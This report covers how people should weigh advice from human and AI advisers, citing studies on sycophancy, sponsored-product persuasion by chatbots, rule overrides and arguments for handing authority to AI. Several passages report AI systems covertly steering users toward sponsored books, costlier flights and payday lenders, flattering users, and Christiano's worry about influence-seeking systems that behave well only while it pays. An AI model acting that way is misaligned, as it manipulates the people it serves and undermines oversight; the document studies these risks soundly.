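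Even an adviser that wants the best for the principal may withhold useful advice to protect its reputation. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) describes an expert who can give simple advice ("do it") or conditional advice ("do it only if this condition holds"). Conditional advice is more useful, but it also reveals whether the expert is competent. In one example, simple advice is right 50% of the time and conditional advice 60%, but the expert still gives simple advice if they value a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as being right in this case. A principal who gets simple advice can ask what facts would change it.

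### Whether to commit to a rule

The table's losses for listening and judging assume that the adviser's messages are as informative as the conflict allows. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much a principal can guarantee herself if the adviser settles on the pattern of messages that is worst for her. The adviser in this model wants the same thing whatever the facts are, like a borrower who wants the largest loan he can get whether or not he can repay it.

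Suppose a bank commits to giving a full loan to anyone who claims to be a good risk and nothing to anyone else. Everyone will make the claim, and the bank may do worse than if it had never asked. Iakovlev proves that fully committing to a rule of this kind guarantees no more than having no advice, and the same is true of deciding every case by judgment.

Mixing the two can guarantee more. Suppose the rule decides half of the applications and a loan officer decides the rest, and applicants don't know which they will face. They will send different messages only if both messages bring the same loan on average. Since the rule gives everything to those who say "good risk", the officer has to give everything to those who say "bad risk". A sensible officer would do that only if certain that those applicants were good risks, so the messages reveal the truth in reverse.

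The bank loses a lot by learning it this way, because the rule gets all of its own cases wrong. The bank can reduce this loss by letting the rule decide nearly every case and making the two messages almost equally attractive to applicants. In another of Iakovlev's examples, a health insurer sets premiums for three types of customer. With no information from customers, its payoff is 0.21. The best mixture guarantees 0.23 and requires only one yes-or-no question. Full commitment could achieve 0.27 if customers cooperated, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement on 0.21.

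None of this weakens the case for a default that ignores the adviser, since nothing the adviser says can reduce its payoff. A policy that responds mechanically to advice, such as "sell whenever the assistant says to sell", is risky. The guarantee also doesn't cover the case where every applicant sends the same message, which the bank can't prevent. A principal can't secure more than the default's payoff against an adviser determined to reveal nothing.

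### How people respond to biased human advisers

Conflicts of interest can cost clients a lot. A lecture from Gresham College (2025) describes an adviser who persuaded a retiree to put all their savings into a variable annuity (an investment sold by insurers) that charged 3.5% a year in fees. Index funds could have provided the same strategy for less than 0.1%. Over 20 years, the difference in fees would use up nearly half of the savings.

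Clients' own judgment doesn't protect them much, according to an experiment by the economists Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun that Vereckey describes in *Want to invest wisely?* Participants answered eight finance questions, rated their own knowledge, and then watched a randomly assigned video of an adviser recommending either active or passive investing. Schoar and Sun treated passive investing as the better advice, which fits the record of index funds.

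People who knew a lot about finance could tell good advice from bad. Those who knew little moved towards whichever strategy they had just heard recommended. A third group, who scored badly on the questions but rated their own knowledge highly, preferred advisers who recommended active investing and resisted advice to invest passively.

An adviser who depends on good ratings can therefore earn them by telling overconfident clients to pick stocks. Training a language model on users' ratings can create the same incentive to flatter, and Claude's excessive agreement rose when users pushed back, which fits this pattern. Flattery is harder to correct for than a commission because it leans towards whatever the saver already wants, not in a fixed direction. But she can ask her question without revealing what she hopes to hear.

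### How well AI systems can steer people

AI companies also have commercial reasons to influence users. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue from them within six weeks. An advertisement next to an answer does not necessarily affect the answer, but a company that runs an assistant can also instruct it to favor certain products.

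*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. In the study, 2,012 people who often read e-books chose a book from a large catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

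Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The last column shows the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
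| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most of the influence came from what the chatbot said, since putting sponsored books first had little effect. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who picked a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing that an adviser has an interest is evidently not enough for people to resist the adviser's influence.

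The experiment measured influence, not harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Participants whom the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered $1 in exchange. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. The choice also involved little money, and people may be more careful with a pension.

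Sponsorship can cost users money by leading an AI assistant to recommend a more expensive product. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models act as the assistant on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The user could fly to Mumbai on a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, averaged 53%.

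When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. At the midpoint of each price range, the sponsored flight costs $750 more, so the average overpayment with the open-weight models would fall from about $350 a trip to less than $10.

A table helps because the user can see the prices and apply her own rule, such as "take the cheapest flight that arrives on time". It is less useful to someone who doesn't know which facts matter. When the operator had told the model to promote payday lenders and a user described financial distress, the open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did in all 200. A table comparing payday lenders might still leave out the option of not borrowing from one.

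These were mostly small or older models, so the rates may not apply to the best assistants of late 2026. But an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues set out to reproduce, found that most of the 23 leading models it tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

A second opinion from another AI system helps less if the adviser can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyzes an adviser that knows what a client's own AI assistant will recommend. Suppose the adviser wants the client to hold 60% of her savings in stocks, the assistant will suggest 40%, and she averages the two recommendations she receives. The adviser can recommend 80% so that she ends up at 60%.

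If the adviser doesn't know whether she will ask the assistant, no single recommendation can bring her to 60% in both cases. Keeping her second opinions unpredictable therefore makes her harder to steer. It also makes her harder to help, because an honest adviser could otherwise use the same method to offset the assistant's mistakes.

### Whether more capable advisers are more dangerous

More capable AI systems might be better at steering people, but they might also know so much more that their clients would still be better off. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, fears that they will become better at manipulation. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that training by trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, and less well for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping them find out the truth. A system can also learn to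 make people feel less uncertain without teaching them anything.

Christiano expects the gap between these measures and people's real goals to widen as AI improves. For example, investors who want to do some good with their money might end up with advisers who only make them believe they are having an impact. He also fears that training could produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain more of it.

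In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that the economics of agency gives little support to this fear. Economists have studied at length what principals lose when agents know or do things the principals can't see. They have found that the losses grow when results are noisy, agents are hard to replace or agents can coordinate with one another, but not that smarter agents cause larger losses, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest.

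Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that more capable agents would leave the child worse off, and he suspects the child would be better off with them.

Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's argument with examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, ruled for 36 days before his chief administrator overthrew him. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument holds only where institutions or rivals are strong enough to punish agents who betray their principals. Readers objected that he had selected cases where the arrangement failed. Testing whether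 the gap in ability mattered would require comparing how often advisers overthrew child rulers and adult rulers.

Hanson shows that greater ability doesn't automatically make an agent worse for its principal. But the models he relies on provide little information about his own example, because they rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. They also usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract between them. These models don't cover an adviser that finds a way to harm the principal that she has never thought of, so the modest losses they predict are weak evidence that such an adviser would be safe.

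Christiano describes how training could produce systems that seek influence, but says he doesn't know how often it would. The book experiment supports a narrower part of his argument. When the chatbot was trying to persuade participants and no label or warning told them so, fewer than one in four noticed any bias. Many people are therefore already in the position of Hanson's child, at least when choosing a book.

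In the cheap-talk model, the saver gains from an adviser's knowledge as long as the adviser's bias is small. Greater ability may leave that bias unchanged but make it harder to notice. A more capable adviser is therefore a better choice when the principal knows what it wants or can rely on outside checks.

### Ignoring arguments one cannot judge

Hanson's twelve-year-old can also refuse to be argued into anything unusual, a defense that requires no insight into an agent's motives. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this policy *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about ancient history and found them obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

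Reading other eccentric historians finally helped him. Their theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

Alexander points out that this is correct by the rules of probability. When someone hears a convincing argument for a claim, her odds that it is true should change as follows:

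$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing argument}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{convincing argument}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 10% chance that an unusual investment is good, or odds of 1 to 9. If she would hear a convincing argument for 90% of good investments and 30% of bad ones, hearing one triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. But if a skilled adviser can argue just as convincingly for bad investments as for good ones, she is equally likely to hear a convincing argument either way, so hearing one should leave her estimate at 10%. An adviser's arguments can therefore become less informative as it gets more persuasive, even if the arguments are no worse than before.

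The policy has a serious drawback: the saver also ignores good arguments. Alexander accepts that people who never learned this helplessness are more likely to fall for false medicine or extremist politics. But he thinks they are the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. If everyone followed the policy, such mistakes might never be discovered. He himself applies it only to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about.

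Keeping one's old opinion is also different from following the default. Someone who already thinks there is a 30% chance that a mole needs examining should have it examined if her threshold for doing so is 20%, even if she gives no weight to an AI system's argument for an examination. The policy applies only to arguments. A low fee she can confirm herself, or an adviser's record on cases like hers, is still good evidence, because a bad adviser could not produce it as easily as a good one.

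She can test whether she needs the policy by deliberately repeating Alexander's experience. She asks an AI system for the best case for selling her index fund and then, in a fresh conversation, for the best case for keeping it. If both convince her, the arguments are not a good guide to what she should do.

### Deciding in advance what the adviser may influence

The labels and warning in the book experiment barely reduced the chatbot's influence, so a principal shouldn't count on resisting persuasion once a conversation has begun. She can decide beforehand which questions the adviser may influence, and how far. A saver's list might look like this:

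| Question | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Which accounts are tax-free? | Name them, so that she can check the official rules |
| Which index fund should she buy? | Fill in a table of fees, from which she picks the cheapest broad fund |
| How much should she hold in stocks? | Choose any share from 40% to 60% |
| Should she borrow to invest, or put her savings into one company? | Nothing |

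The assistant has the most freedom where she can easily check its answers. The range for stocks works like the limit in the cheap-talk model. She benefits from what the assistant knows about her circumstances, and the range limits how far a hidden bias can move her. If she suspects a bias towards stocks, she can lower only the top of the range. The last row contains the questions on which a persuasive but wrong answer could ruin her.

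She should write the list without the assistant's help and change it only at a scheduled review. Otherwise an assistant trying to get her to buy one company's shares could first persuade her that the last row is too strict.

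## Deciding who may depart from the rule, and when

A principal who changes her rule only at scheduled reviews will eventually face a case where following it looks foolish. In the standard example, from Meehl's 1954 book, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

A broken leg is a good reason for an exception because it almost settles the question, a glance at the plaster cast confirms it, and the formula leaves it out, since broken legs are too rare for its builders to have given them a weight. Most exceptions people make lack at least one of these qualities. Nobody else can confirm a manager's good feeling about an applicant. A parole officer who worries about a prisoner's long record is relying on a verifiable fact, but the formula has probably counted it already.

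Exceptions are tempting anyway, because a close look at any case turns up something unusual. People also rarely find out what would have happened if they had followed the rule. A manager who hires a low-scoring applicant and sees him do well will remember it as good judgment, although the high scorer she turned down might have done even better.

### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a rule that gives yes-or-no answers is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides it in 100 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 40 of those. Since there are only two possible answers, the rule was right in the other 60. The overrides add 40 correct answers and remove 60, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

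She did have some insight. The rule is wrong in 20% of all cases but in 40% of the ones she chose, so she found its errors twice as often as someone choosing at random would have. If she overrides a share $s$ of all cases, and the rule is wrong in a share $q$ of those, accuracy changes by

$$s(2q-1)$$

Here that is 0.1 × (0.8 − 1), or −2 percentage points. Overrides help only if $q$ is above one half, meaning the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she chooses.

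This gets harder as the rule gets better. Let $A$ be the rule's accuracy, $h$ the chance that she overrides it when it is wrong, and $f$ the chance that she overrides it when it is right. She improves on the rule only if

$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{A}{1-A}$$

| Accuracy of the rule | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
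| 95% | 19 |

In the example, she overrode 40 of the rule's 200 errors (20%) and 60 of its 800 correct answers (7.5%), so she was 2.7 times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. Overriding at these rates would improve a rule that is right 60% of the time, but it makes this one, which is right 80% of the time, less accurate.

When there are more than two possible answers, spotting an error isn't enough to justify departing from the rule, because her own answer may be wrong too. Unequal stakes also change the threshold for departing, just as they do when she decides whether to follow advice.

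### Managers and judges who overruled a formula

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The firms cared a lot about how long workers stayed, because half left within about 99 days and the first few weeks were paid training.

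Workers hired after the test arrived stayed about 25% longer. The economists then examined 91,000 of these hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better color went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

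To check whether managers had seen something good in the applicants they preferred, Hoffman and colleagues followed applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not measurably increase it.

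The study has no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after a green one declined appears to have overruled the test. The jobs were also simple, and a manager's impressions may be more useful when the work is complicated.

Bail judges did badly too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a point score recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offense. They overrode the score in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

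A detained defendant has no chance to misbehave, so it is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override the score and detain someone. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the defendants of judges who release nearly everyone show how those detained by other judges would have behaved. The economists used this to compare each judge's results with those the judge would have had by following the score and releasing the same share of people. Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

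The other 10% of judges beat the score. They resembled their colleagues in politics and experience and overrode it about as often, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money troubles, which the score leaves out. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

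*Man and machine* reports a milder outcome from a randomized trial, the first trial of a bail risk score. The result was null, and judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Judges may also respond to a recommendation for reasons other than the information in it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases with and without an explicit recommendation and finds that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One plausible reason is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

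### People and AI systems together

The largest body of evidence on AI advice is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In nearly all of them, a person had the final say. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

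When people were better than the AI, people and the AI together beat either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, letting people decide produced results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Two recent medical studies fit this pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, so the physicians would have done even better by adopting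 all of its answers.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a much weaker AI adviser. It had outperformed the treating clinicians across 6,928 past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did poorly on complicated cases. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians up to six such cases each, after a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment.

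The table compares these studies with two of the experiments in the meta-analysis. It gives the percentage of correct or optimal decisions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Questions about skin disease | 70.8 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Complicated sepsis cases | 47.1 | 31.8 | 56.3 |

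In the first two rows, the AI was better than the people, who lost part of its advantage by overruling it. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so a drop in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that people were wrong in more than half of their overrides. In the last two rows, people were better than the AI, and they did better still when they used it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

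The sepsis result is uncertain because the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. Physicians were about as likely to copy a bad recommendation exactly as a good one. But they often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose of fluids, and these nearby choices were optimal far more often than choices further away.

Other medical studies mostly compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, which makes the combination look better. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reviewing an AI system's recommendations, with very few harmful changes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians who used AI for a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis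 than those with conventional resources, and those who used it for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. These results are good reasons to give doctors AI advice, but they don't show whether letting a doctor make the final decision is better than simply following the advice.

AI systems have improved a lot since the experiments in the meta-analysis, and CORA used a model that was already well behind the best. More tasks now probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

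### Abandoning a rule after one mistake

People also make the opposite error of abandoning a good rule entirely. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play admissions officers and predict how well past business students had done. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, while others saw the results of their own forecasts, of both, or of neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

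The model was better in all five of the paper's studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in a task about students, and 90–97% larger in one about airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's results and the human ones were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing human forecasters make mistakes did not put people off them in the same way.

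A principal therefore can't rely on a rule's good record to keep people following it. Letting them adjust the rule slightly may work better. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A college could let its admissions officer move any applicant's total up or down by two points. This changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff, so the officer can do little damage, and she may be less inclined to ignore the formula altogether.

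### Who should propose the exception

The usual arrangement lets a person override the AI system or the rule. That person can use knowledge the computer never receives, as the best bail judges did, and is answerable for the decision. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews in which clinicians treated the ability to override as a nonnegotiable safety feature. However, most people override badly, and the few who do it well are hard to recognize in advance.

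Alternatively, the rule decides and an AI system proposes exceptions. For example, the system reads every patient's notes and flags the few that contain a fact the point score omits. The rule stands unless a person confirms the fact. Language models are good at this kind of reading, and staff need to check only the flagged cases. If the system flags nothing, the principal is no worse off than under the rule.

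The danger is that the proposals may all lean the same way. In the bail study, court officers could similarly recommend overriding the score in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. An AI system with a hidden bias could likewise report only the facts that support that bias. This arrangement also has less evidence behind it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided a task between people and AI beforehand, and the average gain over the better of people or AI working alone was not statistically significant.

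A more ambitious design has the AI system speak only when it expects its advice to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, start from the fact that advice can improve an expert's decision only by contradicting it. The expert then has to spend time working out who is right. In a simplified version of their idea, the expert decides first, and the system contradicts her only if

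$$a\,\big[pG-(1-p)L\big]>k$$

Here $a$ is the chance that she accepts the advice, $p$ the chance that it is right, $G$ the gain from accepting right advice, $L$ the loss from accepting wrong advice, and $k$ the cost of her time. This assumes that she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Suppose the system estimates $p$ at 75%, $G$ and $L$ are both $1,000, and reconsidering costs $150. Accepted advice is then worth $500 on average. If she accepts 40% of the advice, giving it is worth 0.4 × $500 = $200, which is more than $150, so the system gives the advice. If she accepts only 20%, giving it is worth $100, so the system withholds it.

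A less accurate system can therefore be the better adviser if it does well on the kinds of cases a particular expert handles poorly. Wolczynski and colleagues found that such advisers added more value than ordinary ones and avoided making decisions worse, but the experts in their tests were simulated. Real experts might take the system's silence as approval.

Evidence from radiology supports part of the idea. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a randomized study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. By one standard measure, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and it did harm when the model was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases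 it is confident about. Doctors would read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure.

Selective advice has drawbacks. The system needs records of each expert's accuracy, confidence and willingness to accept advice, which few organizations have. It also learns what will convince each expert, and an adviser with its own interests could use that knowledge to steer them. When the system withholds advice, the expert may also miss a useful disagreement. In the sepsis study, a few physicians wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of those physicians had received a single firm recommendation.

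The choice among these arrangements depends mainly on whether the people, the rule or the AI system is most accurate alone. If tests show that the people are more accurate than the AI system, the people should have the final say. If the rule or the AI system is more accurate, a short list of exceptions is safer than a general right to override. Selective advice suits a large organization that has the records it needs and can test the method on its own staff.

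### Writing the list of exceptions

The hospital that uses a point score to decide which patients to call after discharge could list in advance the reasons that justify departing from the score.

| Reason | What staff may do |
|---|---|
| The patient has moved to a nursing home | Skip the call once the home confirms it |
| Pharmacy records show that nobody collected her medicines | Add a call |
| A nurse thought she seemed anxious | Nothing, but nurses could rate every patient and the score could include the rating |
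| An AI system gives six reasons why she is at special risk | Nothing, unless one of them is a fact on this list |

Each permitted reason is a fact that someone can confirm without relying on the person or system that raised it. Attaching a source to an argument is not enough, because a citation can make a wrong answer look as if it has been checked. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians read CORA's sources and rated whether they supported its answer. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, and in 15 of the 23 where one did. They were not careless, since apparent support usually meant that CORA was right.

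No list can include every broken leg, because the most decisive facts are often unforeseen. The hospital can allow a few unlisted exceptions, each with a second person's approval. Limiting their number makes people save them for the strongest cases. Suppose the person who overrode a rule 100 times was right in 14 of the 20 cases she felt surest about and in 26 of the other 80. If she could override only 20 times, she would gain 14 correct answers and lose 6, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 80.8%. This works only if she is right more often when she feels surer.

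For every override, staff should record the rule's answer, their own answer, the fact they relied on and the outcome. Some outcomes can't be observed, though. If a nurse skips a call, nobody learns what it would have found. The hospital can fix this by making a random fifth of the skipped calls anyway, which takes little effort. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to test its judges, so it has to compare judges with one another.

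Scores for individuals are often too noisy to act on. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still could not reliably tell how good each one was. Pooling everyone's overrides and scoring them by reason is more practical. The hospital might stop accepting a reason if it was right in fewer than half of its first 50 uses. A reason that is right 70% of the time would almost never fail this test, while one that is right 40% of the time would pass only about one time in ten. The hospital can also use this test to decide whether a person with a long enough record keeps the power to override.

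The hospital should set this test before anyone makes an exception. People who have just seen the rule fail are poor judges of whether to keep it, even when they can see that it has the better record.

A saver will never make 50 exceptions, so she can't judge from her record whether they improve on the rule. She should depart from it only for facts that nearly settle the decision, such as losing her job or learning that her index fund is about to close.

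If an exception keeps proving right, the hospital should add it to the rule at the next review. For example, once the rule adds points to a patient's score for uncollected medicines, nobody has to override the score to account for them.

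## Large one-off decisions that cannot be scored

A country decides only once whether to let AI systems run its courts, so it can't judge that choice over repeated uses, the way a hospital can judge a kind of exception to its default policy after 50 uses. Many decisions about strategy, policy and the direction of research have the same problem. Their results take years to appear, and nobody learns what the rejected option would have led to.

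### Why scored evidence carries over poorly

Suppose an AI system has been right in 90% of 200 decisions about where a retailer should open shops. The retailer now asks it whether to close all the shops and sell only online. The retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system's skill carries over to this question, and that otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss. The chance that the advice is right is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. Another 1,000 good decisions about shop locations would hardly change this figure, because the main doubt is whether skill at choosing locations carries over to the new question.

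Mistakes also matter more in a single large decision. A retailer with 200 shops can survive 20 bad locations, but it may not survive a wrong decision to close every shop.

Developers face the same lack of feedback when they train AI systems. A reader commenting on Ben Goldhaber's essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI can become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where there is plenty of data or feedback, while lagging in philosophy and long-range strategy. The skills that a principal finds hardest to test may therefore also be the ones that developers find hardest to teach.

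### What researchers have measured

Research planning is one of the few areas where people have tried to measure AI judgment on open-ended choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

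Baig and colleagues built the test from 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs of proposals that a researcher felt strongly confident about and scored at least two points apart.

This filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Even the filtered labels are opinions, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

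A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time on a test this short, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Every other leading model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Swapping the order of two proposals, which should not matter, also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Someone who asks an AI system to choose between two strategies can check for this by asking again with the order reversed.

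A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might help, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found AI ahead of human experts at a different task, choosing experiments. It compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, measuring how much computing each needed for its experiments to reach a given score. A model that needed 50 hours of computing would count as twice as efficient as the best expert attempt if that attempt needed 100. Leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months).

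The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, the researchers had already chosen the problem, and the model could use the result of each experiment to plan the next. In TASTE, the model had to judge a whole project before anyone had tried it. Choosing a strategy is usually more like TASTE, while carrying one out offers more chances to learn.

Another way to score such judgments is to see what happened later. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, as a sign of how much they helped their field. This avoids relying on a few experts' opinions, although papers on fashionable topics also tend to be cited more quickly.

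Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including planning research projects. In November, six models fell short of its standard for employees, and Hong notes that they included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. According to Hong and colleagues, one reason models can score well on benchmarks but fall short on real work is that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools teach to a test.

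### The case for handing over authority

The largest such decision is whether to let AI systems make the others. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually do so. He expects AI systems to become more virtuous than people, because developers build them with moral aims, while people evolved through a process that had none. He also expects them to be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that develop too quickly for people. He compares the change to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others.

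His essay sets six conditions that AI systems should meet first. The last column of the table gives a difficulty with each.

| Condition | Evidence that would support it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behavior when misbehaving is possible, or research that reveals the system's motives | The system may recognize a test |
| Skill in philosophy | Benchmarks and surveys of philosophers | Philosophers disagree about the right answers |
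| No lock-in | Values that change with new evidence | People may still be unable to take power back |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | A coherent system can have bad aims |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before AI makes most of them | Less able judges have to measure it |
| Testing | Success in smaller tasks, such as running a company, then a period of advising on large ones | Success in business may not carry over to government |

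Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current AI systems lack the necessary coherence, so his argument doesn't justify handing over authority now, but it is a reason to avoid rules that would permanently prevent a handover.

He also argues that the stakes are enormous. He guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. If the best world is worth 100, the unguided one is worth less than 1. A 2% chance of the best world would then be better than the certainty of an unguided one, as long as failure was worth at least zero. But a failed handover could be worth much less than zero, for instance if it left people permanently under a cruel government. The conclusion depends heavily on guesses that nobody can test.

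### The doubt about validation

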